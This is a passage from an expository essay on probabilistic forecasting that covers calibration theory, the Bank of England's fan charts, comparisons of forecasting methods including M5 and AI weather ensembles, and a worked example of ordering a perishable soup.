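Each row is an accurate count, and tomorrow belongs to all four classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but neither rainy days nor market days is the narrower class here, and their rates lie on opposite sides of the overall rate. Only three days were both rainy and market days. A model can supply an estimate for such days. If rain and markets are unrelated among days with high demand, and also among the others, combining the odds gives a 54% chance of high demand. If rain keeps people away from markets in particular, the right figure could be far lower, and three days are too few to tell whether it does.

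One attempt to define the "true" probability of rain used the long-run frequency of rain on days that are identical in all relevant respects. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid doubted that selecting such days means much in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection. Regression doesn't avoid this problem, because it replaces the choice of a class of days with a choice of covariates and of a rule for combining them, and those choices also need to be justified.

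### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid's prequential principle avoids this difficulty, because it judges forecasts only against the outcomes. How much a good record proves is another matter.

Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain each day, and an opponent who controls the weather makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. It then rains after every low forecast and never after a high one, so no deterministic method can be calibrated against this opponent. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra describe forecasting as a game of this kind, which Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomise. They proved that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated on any sequence. Gupta and Ramdas explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) that the opponent may see everything the forecaster does except the randomisation.

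The reason is easiest to see in a later proof by Dean Foster, *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*. Sort the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. A bin is in order if the share of rainy days among its forecasts lies between its edges, or if the forecaster has never used it. Each day the forecaster does the following:

1. If some bin is in order, announce a forecast from that bin.
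2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bins where the lower one has had too much rain and the upper one too little. Such a pair must exist, because the bottom bin can't have had too little rain and the top bin can't have had too much.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to how far each is out.

Suppose it rained on 28 of the 40 days with a forecast of 50–60%, four more than the upper edge allows, and on 24 of the 50 days with a forecast of 60–70%, six fewer than the lower edge requires. For tomorrow, the forecaster picks the lower bin with probability 0.6 and the upper with probability 0.4. Rain would increase the error if the forecast is in the lower bin and reduce it if the forecast is in the upper bin, and a dry day would do the reverse. Because the bins share the 60% edge and the probabilities balance their errors, these effects on the sum of squared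 errors cancel in expectation, whether or not it rains. The expected sum therefore grows by at most 1 a day. After 10,000 days, the typical error in any bin is at most about 100 days, or 1% of the total, and this percentage shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of days $T$ grows. Gupta and Ramdas prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

A weather forecaster can be calibrated without looking at the sky, so calibration alone is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the process, or even that there is a process to know about.

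Stricter tests don't remove the difficulty. Gneiting and colleagues describe work by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer that treats forecasting as a game with three players: a forecaster, a sceptic who bets against the forecasts, and reality, which chooses the outcomes without drawing them from any distribution. With some randomisation, the forecaster can withstand any betting strategy fixed in advance, and each such strategy amounts to a statistical test.

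A comparison between forecasters is harder to fake than a test of one forecaster alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that when one of two forecasters knows the true distribution, a simple test on their joint record can identify which one. Even if there is no true distribution, one forecaster can still have had a lower average Brier score than another over a thousand days. The reply that appeals to forecasters' records therefore holds for rivals judged by a proper score on the same outcomes, but only for their past performance. Expecting the better forecaster to stay better requires an assumption about how the process will behave.

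### Processes that change or react

Suppose demand at the shop is normal with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, independently each day, and a rival may open next door and reduce daily demand by 100 units. No rival opened during the 300 days of records. If the chance of one opening is 1 in 500 each day, demand a hundred days from now has an 18% chance of falling below 440. The chance is 2% if a rival opens with probability 1 in 5,000 each day, and 0.1% if no rival can open. The probability of 300 days without a rival opening is 55% if the daily chance is 1 in 500 and 94% if it is 1 in 5,000, so the records barely help to tell which is right.

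For tomorrow's demand the choice hardly matters, since the chance of a fall below 440 is under half a percent in every case. At a long horizon, the choice largely determines the lower tail. The forecaster has to get the chance of a break from somewhere else, such as the history of other shops, which raises the reference-class problem again. The resulting distribution is still meaningful, but its tail depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement.

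Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose 600 people would visit a museum on a free day if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast deters one person for every two visitors it predicts. Announcing 600 would bring 300 visitors, while announcing 400 would bring 400. The distribution of attendance then depends on the announcement, and the forecaster looks for a forecast that stays right after publication. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists if the public's reaction is continuous. Otherwise it may not exist. If 600 people come when the forecast is below 500 and 300 come when it is 500 or more, every forecast is wrong.

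Forecasts can also lead people to outcomes that confirm them. In a separate paper, Foster and Vohra studied players who repeatedly play a game and respond to forecasts of each other's moves. If the forecasts are calibrated, play tends towards correlated equilibria, patterns of joint play in which nobody gains by departing from their own part.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

All of these problems arise with the fan charts that the Bank of England has used since the 1990s to publish its forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. The shaded bands of each chart widen as the forecast looks further ahead. The Bank expects the outcome to fall in the darkest band 30 times in 100, in each of two lighter pairs of bands another 30 times, and outside the fan the remaining 10 times. The chart doesn't show how those last 10 outcomes are distributed, so it is not quite a full distribution.

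Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the fan charts in his 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England. The width of each chart was based on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then adjusted the width and skew by judgement. Bernanke found little data or analysis behind these adjustments and thought they conveyed a false sense of precision. The charts also ignored the links between variables, and making them consistent would have needed hundreds of simulations. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts.

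Most of these complaints are about how the Bank estimated the distribution, and better methods could meet them, but one is more basic. Bernanke noted that past errors don't account for changes in the structure of the economy or in the shocks that hit it, and that simulation also fails if the distribution of shocks is unstable. The forecasts were also conditional on the interest rates that markets expected. In November 2022 that assumption produced a projection of a long recession, but the Committee probably expected lower rates, so the chart described a future that the Committee didn't expect.

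*The Bernanke Review* (Aikman and Barwell, 2024) collects replies from economists who follow the Bank of England. David Aikman pointed out that one can check over the years how often outcomes fell inside the fan chart's bands, but that it is unclear how to hold anyone to account for a scenario. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Monetary Policy Committee, thought the choice of scenarios was even more arbitrary than the fan chart. Richard Barwell argued that policy should be based on the probability-weighted mean, which scenarios can't identify, and that estimating a distribution forces a committee to think about what matters.

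Kate Barker, another former member, was less attached to the charts. She recalled that critics in the early 2000s found the inflation fans too wide, until the financial crisis produced outcomes that had looked improbable on the charts. The Committee widened the fans during the crisis, but in her time the moment never seemed right to say that uncertainty had fallen.

In April 2024 the Bank of England (2024) committed to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, but it has kept its fan charts. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explained that the charts would continue "for now", with widths based on past forecast errors, and that the Committee would express the balance of risks in words. When war in the Middle East made energy prices unusually uncertain, the April issue of the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set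 out three scenarios and, as Taylor (2026) remarked in *Central reservations*, nothing one could call a central forecast. The July issue brought back the central projection, alongside two scenarios that the Bank warned did not reflect the full distribution of risks.

The November issue takes the same approach. It raised the central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 to 4.0%, from 2.1% in July. The fan charts around it are based on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic as exceptional, and are not meant to show which way the risks lean. Leaving out the pandemic is a choice of reference class. The charts now show the range of outcomes to expect if future errors resemble most past ones. This is easier to defend than the old adjusted fans, but it no longer represents the Committee's beliefs.

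### Scenarios, sets of probabilities and robust decisions

Dhami and colleagues define a scenario as a plausible story for how events could unfold. Unlike a band, it shows why inflation might be high and what would happen to growth and unemployment at the same time. In the Bank's November report, inflation at the end of 2027 is 5.5% if energy prices stay high and feed into wages, and 3.6% if demand weakens. But without probabilities, nobody can compute an expected loss from these figures or score them afterwards.

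Shamik Dhar, in Aikman and Barwell's collection, described how his team at an investment firm gives each scenario a probability and a spread, mixes the resulting distributions, and draws fan charts from the mixture. With weights of 50% on the Bank's central projection and 25% each on the scenarios of high energy prices and weak demand, mean inflation would be 4.3%. With weights of 60%, 10% and 30%, it would be 4.0%. Weighting the scenarios restores the predictive distribution but leaves open where the weights come from.

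Another approach uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they give black less than a one-third chance. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they give black more than a one-third chance. No single distribution fits both choices, but a set of distributions does if people judge each bet by the distribution in the set that is least favorable to it.

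Suppose the baker, who wants the 80% quantile, knows only that mean demand lies between 90 and 110 pies, with a standard deviation of 20. The best order ranges from 107 to 127 pies, depending on which distribution in the set is used. A baker who maximises expected profit in the worst case orders 107, and gives up about 34 dollars a day in expected profit if the mean is really 110. One who minimises the largest possible regret orders about 117, and never gives up more than about 7 dollars a day in expected profit. Sets are also hard to check. A wide enough set is never wrong, and Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability.

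Robust decision-making means comparing actions and choosing one that does tolerably well in every scenario considered. In the Bank of England's November simulations, a model-based path for interest rates averages 0.7 points higher than in the central projection if energy prices stay high, and 0.5 points lower if demand weakens. A committee can ask how bad the outcome would be if it followed the path for one scenario and the other occurred. It needs no probabilities for that, but it does need a list of scenarios, and the answer depends on which ones are included. If the worst-case baker adds a collapse in mean demand to 60, the order falls from 107 to 77, however remote the collapse. Leaving the collapse off the list because it is too unlikely is a judgement of probability.

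## Choosing a forecasting method

For a shop's daily sales or tomorrow's temperature, the record is usually long and stable enough to estimate a distribution, and the practical problem is choosing among many methods. The methods differ in which parts of the distribution they return and which shapes they allow, so forecasters should narrow the choice by how the forecast will be used before comparing accuracy.

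A forecaster can work through these questions in order:

1. Which number or probability does the decision use? An order uses one quantile, and a flood warning uses the chance of passing a threshold. A forecast for unknown readers should give the whole distribution.
2. Does the decision depend on one future value or on several together? If a delivery must last a week, the forecaster needs the distribution of the week's total, and so a method that produces paths.
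3. What values can the outcome take? A normal curve with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.3 gives a 24% chance of negative sales. No continuous density, whatever its shape, gives any probability to selling exactly none.
4. How long is the record, and does the early part still resemble the present? Twenty observations can't locate a 99% quantile unless the forecaster assumes a shape for the tail.
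5. How much computing can each forecast use? A method that takes ten minutes suits a quarterly inflation forecast but not 30,000 products every night.
6. How will somebody score the forecasts? The score should follow from the answer to the first question, and the forecaster should settle it before seeing any results.

Besher and colleagues recommend a similar order in their September 2026 survey. They start with the output required for the decision, then ask which assumptions about dependence and calibration are defensible, and consider the computing budget last. Their flowchart leads to a few candidate families of methods, without identifying a best one.

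### How each family produces a distribution

The method that takes the least work is to add past errors to any point forecast. If the point forecast for tomorrow is 524 units and the last 99 forecasts had errors between −41 and +38, the 99 sums form a sample of possible outcomes between 483 and 562. Allen and colleagues call this dressing the forecast with residuals. The resulting distributions are automatically calibrated on the data that supplied the errors, because each outcome has the same rank in its own forecast as its error has among all the errors.

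That guarantee doesn't carry over to new data, where errors are usually larger than on the data used for fitting. The errors should therefore come from a period after the fitting data, and each forecast horizon needs its own set. The method also gives the same spread after a quiet day as after a busy one, and it gives no probability to outcomes further from the forecast than the worst past error. It can even predict negative sales. For a product that sells about one unit a day, adding an error of −1.5 to a forecast of 0.9 gives −0.6.

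ARIMA and state-space models describe how the series evolves, so simulating them gives whole paths of future values. An ARIMA model predicts the next value, or the next change, from recent values and recent errors, and the shop's rule is one of the simplest examples. A state-space model adds unobserved quantities, such as a drifting level of demand. In the earlier shop example with a drifting level, the forecast's standard deviation grows from 21.0 units for tomorrow to 23.5 four weeks ahead. These models have few parameters, so a short record can be enough to fit them. The standard versions assume normal disturbances with a constant spread, and most software produces plug-in distributions. For counts, the modeller has to replace the normal distribution with a suitable one.

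Neural networks can learn from thousands of related series at once. DeepAR, an influential early example from Amazon, reads a series one step at a time and outputs the parameters of a distribution that the user has chosen in advance. Simulation then gives whole paths, as it does for the shop's rule. The method's weak point is the choice of distribution. In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that DeepAR's default, a Student's t distribution, performed poorly on Walmart's sales data. Changing only the distribution, to a negative binomial, which is designed for counts, improved the results greatly.

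Other models output quantiles and don't need a named distribution. Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex are time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections of series. A user supplies the history of a new series and gets quantiles for each future step without further training. Quantiles can describe a distribution of almost any shape. For example, if a product sells nothing on 68% of days, all its quantiles up to the 68% level are 0. However, a set of quantiles doesn't specify the tails beyond its outermost levels.

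Users of a pretrained model don't have to fit it themselves, but they still have to check its output. Besher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adler and others in which many pretrained models were well calibrated on new series, although quality varied considerably between models.

TabPFN-TS divides the outcome's range into bins instead. It turns the series into a table with one row per date and calendar covariates such as the weekday, and the tabular model TabPFN returns a probability for each bin. The bins can represent a spike at zero or two separate peaks, as when a machine makes either no items or ten. Like the quantile models, it forecasts each date separately and doesn't produce paths.

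The most flexible methods generate samples. The adversarial network of Koochali and colleagues (2019) consists of two networks. The generator turns the history and random noise into a possible next value. The discriminator receives the history followed by either the real next value or a generated one, and classifies that value as real or generated. Training adjusts both until the discriminator does no better than guessing, at which point the generated values follow the conditional distribution. In practice, such networks can miss one of several peaks of the distribution or get its tails wrong, and this one forecasts only a single step.

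Diffusion models have largely taken over this role. Training adds noise to real outcomes in small steps and fits a network that reverses each step. To forecast, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the history as an input, until the noise has become a possible future. One run can produce a path for many variables at once, but each run needs many passes through the network. More flexible models aren't always more accurate. In the electricity price forecasts of Lettner and colleagues, for example, the simpler quantile model was more accurate than the normalising flow, another kind of sample generator.

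### What a direct comparison found

Besher and colleagues tested 17 models from these families on three public datasets. One has 144 monthly counts of airline passengers, of which the models forecast the last 12. Another has hourly traffic at 963 road sensors around San Francisco, with a horizon of 24 hours. The third has daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces, with a horizon of 30 days. The table compares the model with the lowest average absolute error of its point forecasts with the model that has the lowest CRPS. (On the traffic data three models tie on the rounded error, and the table uses the scaled version to separate them.)

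| Data | Best point forecasts | Rank of that model by CRPS | Best CRPS | Rank of that model by point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | K2VAE, a sample generator | 11th of 13 | TimesFM-2.5 | 3rd |
| Road traffic | Engression network | 2nd of 13 | Recurrent network with quantile outputs | 5th |
| COVID-19 | Engression network that uses a map of the provinces | 1st of 16 | The same model | 1st |

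Ranking the models by point error and by CRPS gives the same best model on one dataset out of three. On the airline data, the two rankings are broadly similar apart from K2VAE, and the three worst models by point error are also among the four worst by CRPS. K2VAE's point forecasts missed by 18.0 on average, but its CRPS was 46.2. The CRPS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error, so K2VAE's point forecasts alone would have scored 18.0. Its 95% intervals contained all twelve outcomes, but only because they were far too wide.

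Forecasts can also differ in ways that point measures cannot detect. Two versions of one recurrent network issued the same point forecasts for the airline data, with an average error of 37.9. One used limits of fixed width and had a CRPS of 27.5, while the other built its distribution by resampling and had a CRPS of 22.9.

No model family did best on every dataset. The recurrent network with quantile outputs had the best CRPS on the traffic data and the worst on the airline data. Computing time didn't follow a simple pattern either. On the COVID-19 data, the diffusion model took 233 seconds to train and 16 seconds to forecast, while DeepAR took 32 seconds to train and about 0.1 seconds to forecast. Foundation models need no training, but on the 963 traffic sensors TimesFM-2.5 took 186 seconds to produce one set of forecasts and Chronos-2 took 661, while the engression network took 0.05 seconds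 after 24 minutes of training.

These results are too limited to rank the families. Besher and colleagues forecast from a single date in each dataset and ran each model once, with one random seed and its software library's default settings. The airline result rests on 12 values of one series, which is so widely copied that it may have been in a pretrained model's training data. The ranking on the COVID-19 data depends on how the scores are averaged, since the engression network had the lowest mean CRPS but Chronos-2 had the better average rank across the provinces. Besher and colleagues call the results illustrative and list larger public benchmarks that score distributions, including GIFT-Eval with 23 datasets and fev-bench with 96.

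### The M5 competitions

The M5 competitions of 2020 tested point forecasts and distributions on the same data. Walmart supplied 42,840 daily sales series. Of these, 30,490 each covered one product in one store, and the rest were totals for departments, stores, states and so on. Competitors forecast the next 28 days. In the accuracy track, they submitted one number per series and day, which was scored by squared error. In the uncertainty track, they submitted nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5% (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*), which were scored by pinball loss.

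Different people won the M5 competition's accuracy and uncertainty tracks, and the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page lists nobody in the top three of both. But Januschowski and colleagues report that both winners relied on gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. In preliminary experiments, they also found that a general technique for getting distributions from trees could make the accuracy winner's method highly competitive in the uncertainty track.

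Nodalpoint came third in the M5 uncertainty track but 21st in accuracy. According to a Japanese wiki page for competitors, *Uncertainty 上位の解法*, it derived its quantiles from its own point forecasts. The accuracy ranking depends heavily on how one averages over series, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that point forecasting and estimating uncertainty are different skills. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, also ranked the 50 best teams and a simple benchmark, exponential smoothing, by their average rank over all the series.

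| Entry | Official place | Place by average rank over all series | Error on single products in single stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| YeonJun In | 1st | 13th | 0.884 |
| Matthias Anderer | 2nd | 48th | 0.907 |
| wyzJack | 6th | 4th | 0.875 |
| Nodalpoint | 21st | 8th | 0.880 |

The official score gave equal weight to 12 levels of aggregation, from single products up to Walmart's total, and weighted series by their dollar sales. Anderer's entry was excellent for the large totals, but by average rank it came below the benchmark, which was 42nd. Nodalpoint forecast individual products well, so its success in the uncertainty track is less surprising than its official place suggests.

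The sophisticated methods of the 50 best teams improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% for single products. A shop that copied the winning method to order single products would therefore gain little over exponential smoothing.

The uncertainty track shows a similar pattern. The state-space model described in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) came sixth of 909 overall, with a loss of 0.162 against the winner's 0.154, but first for single products in single stores. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) reports that different methods did best at different quantile levels, and suggests choosing the method that did best on the series most like one's own.

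### Record heat

In weather forecasting, comparing point errors and comparing distributions seemed to favour different kinds of model. Several studies found that physics-based models forecast extremes better than AI models do. Most of these studies compared single forecasts from AI models trained on squared error with HRES, one high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

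Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing AI models with HRES on record days mixes two kinds of forecast. The AI models were designed to estimate the mean of the distribution, which is less extreme than most record outcomes. HRES produces one possible future, which may overshoot or undershoot. On record days, it was above the average of the physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, so its error was smaller than that of the AI models. Evaluating forecasts only on days when a record fell favors more extreme forecasts, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

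Their October 2026 study therefore compares AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble. It covers forecasts of 2022 land temperatures at 351,848 grid cells, up to five days ahead. A temperature counts as a record if it exceeds the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The AI models are WeatherNext 2, the operational version of FGN, and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. The study also includes a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, which gives its forecast as a normal distribution fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The first three columns of figures are for forecasts 72 hours ahead, and the last covers all lead times.

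| Forecast | CRPS, improvement on the physics-based ensemble | Brier score for records, improvement | Records observed for each one forecast | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Physics-based | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The AI ensembles were better on records as well as on average, and the probabilities they gave for a record were close to how often records occurred. The uncorrected physics-based ensemble underestimated the chance of a record, and the corrected one overestimated it, probably because its normal curve puts too much probability on extreme heat. Wessel and colleagues also compared the errors of the ensemble means on record days, and the AI models again ranked above the physics-based ensemble. The rankings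 by point and by distribution conflicted in the earlier studies because those studies compared a mean with a single possible outcome.

The ranking also depended on which dataset was used as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contain 622,799 and 795,818 records, but share only 317,268. When forecasts were scored against the reconstruction that the operational AI models had not been tuned to, those models' advantage on records largely disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble was ahead at some lead times. When forecasts were scored against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models led again, and WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The study covers only one year and only temperature, which is smoother than wind or rain.

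In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, however, Kocsis and Baran (2026) found that the European Centre's physics-based ensemble forecast wind substantially better than its AI ensemble at every horizon up to 15 days. They compared the two at more than 9,000 stations from July to November 2025. Statistical correction improved both and removed most of the gap, so a forecaster with local observations should correct the available ensembles before ranking them.

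These comparisons suggest that point error is useful for making a shortlist of methods but unreliable for the final choice. It ignores the forecast's spread, which was K2VAE's problem, and it misleads when the candidates estimate different functionals of the distribution. The final choice should be based on a proper score for the output that the decision uses, computed on cases similar to those the method will have to forecast.

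### Ordering fresh soup two days ahead

Suppose a shop sells a fresh soup that keeps for one day. It orders Wednesday's soup on Monday evening and throws away whatever is left on Wednesday night. A portion costs the shop 2 dollars and sells for 10, as the baker's pies do. Over 200 days with plenty of stock, nobody wanted the soup on 104 days, one customer did on 50, two did on 24, and three or more did on 22. The mean is about 0.92 portions a day. These counts fit a rule in which the chance of at least $k$ customers is $0.48^k$.

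The shop needs one quantile to decide how many portions to order. Under the newsvendor rule, this is the smallest whole number of portions that covers demand with a probability of at least 80%. One portion covers demand on 77% of days and two cover it on 89%, so the shop should order two.

| Portions ordered | Chance that demand exceeds the order | Expected profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0 |
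| 1 | 23% | 2.80 dollars |
| 2 | 11% | 3.10 dollars |
| 3 | 5% | 2.21 dollars |

Choosing a method by absolute error would lead the shop never to stock the soup, because a forecast of zero every day misses by 0.92 portions on average and a forecast of one misses by 0.96. Squared error favours the mean, 0.92, which rounds to one portion and costs the shop 30 cents a day compared with the best order. Zeros are common in retail. Nasios and Vogklis (2023) report in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* that about 68% of the daily sales in the M5 data are zeros, and give this as the reason the organisers chose a squared error.

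The soup keeps for one day, so the shop needs only Wednesday's distribution, not a path over several days. If the soup kept for two days and one delivery had to cover both, three portions would cover the total demand with a probability of 84%, assuming demand on the two days is independent. Adding the two daily orders would give four portions. With a method that outputs only quantiles for separate days, the shop couldn't tell that the fourth portion is unnecessary.

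The outcome is a small whole number, which rules out a normal distribution and makes it awkward to add past errors to a point forecast. A negative binomial regression is a natural starting point, with weekday, price and promotions as covariates. *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (2021) gives an idea of the likely gain. On the M5 data, the Poisson and negative binomial distributions had a pinball loss about 8% lower than ARIMA's, and choosing the best-fitting distribution for each group of series raised the gain to more than 10%. The best competition entries gained about 12% on single products. Most of the available improvement therefore comes from using a distribution for counts.

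Two hundred days are enough to estimate one distribution but not a separate one for each weekday. If the shop used only its 28 Wednesdays, chance variation would lead it to order one portion instead of two about a third of the time. It should fit one model to all its products, so that it can also use other products' Wednesdays to estimate the soup's Wednesday effect.

The record may also understate demand, because it shows only what was sold. A shop that had always stocked one portion would have recorded one sale on 48% of days and none on the rest. The 80% quantile of those records is one, so the shop would keep ordering one portion and never find out that a second would be profitable. On days when the soup sold out, the model should treat the number sold as a lower limit on demand.

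Once the count regression is in place, the shop can compare it with a foundation model, which it can run without training it. Besher and colleagues report that such models give strong point forecasts for epidemic data with many zeros, but that nobody yet knows whether their distributions are equally well calibrated. The comparison should use the pinball loss at the 80% level, which fits the shop's costs as it fits the baker's, on forecasts made two days ahead over several periods. For example, YeonJun In tuned the winning M5 entry on four successive 28-day windows and looked at the variation of the errors as well as their average. Nasios and Vogklis used the last four weeks, the four weeks before that, and the same four weeks a year earlier.

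One product is not enough to compare the methods. Ordering two portions instead of one earns an extra 30 cents a day on average, but each day it either gains 8 dollars or loses 2, with a standard deviation of 4.21 dollars. The average gain would take about 770 days to reach twice its standard error, but only eight days across 100 similar products with independent sales. If the alternative isn't clearly better, the shop should keep the count regression, which costs less to run and is easier to fix when a price or a supplier changes.

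### When a point forecast is enough

A single number is enough when the rest of the distribution can't change the decision. Suppose the original shop, whose forecast for tomorrow is normal with mean 524 and standard deviation 16, could buy only in pallets of 300 units. Demand will almost certainly be between 301 and 600, which calls for two pallets, so the shopkeeper needs to know only that the forecast is near 524. Someone who adds up forecasts to plan next year's revenue also needs only the means.

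A point forecast is also enough when the spread never changes. In the original shop the standard deviation is 16 every day, so the 80% quantile is always the point forecast plus 13.5 units. A forecaster can estimate that margin once and then update only the point forecast each day. This fails when demand varies more on busy days, or when it is a small count, as with the soup, because a fixed margin then covers demand too often on some days and too rarely on others.

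Even then the forecaster should name the functional, since the soup's mean is 0.92 portions and its median is 0.
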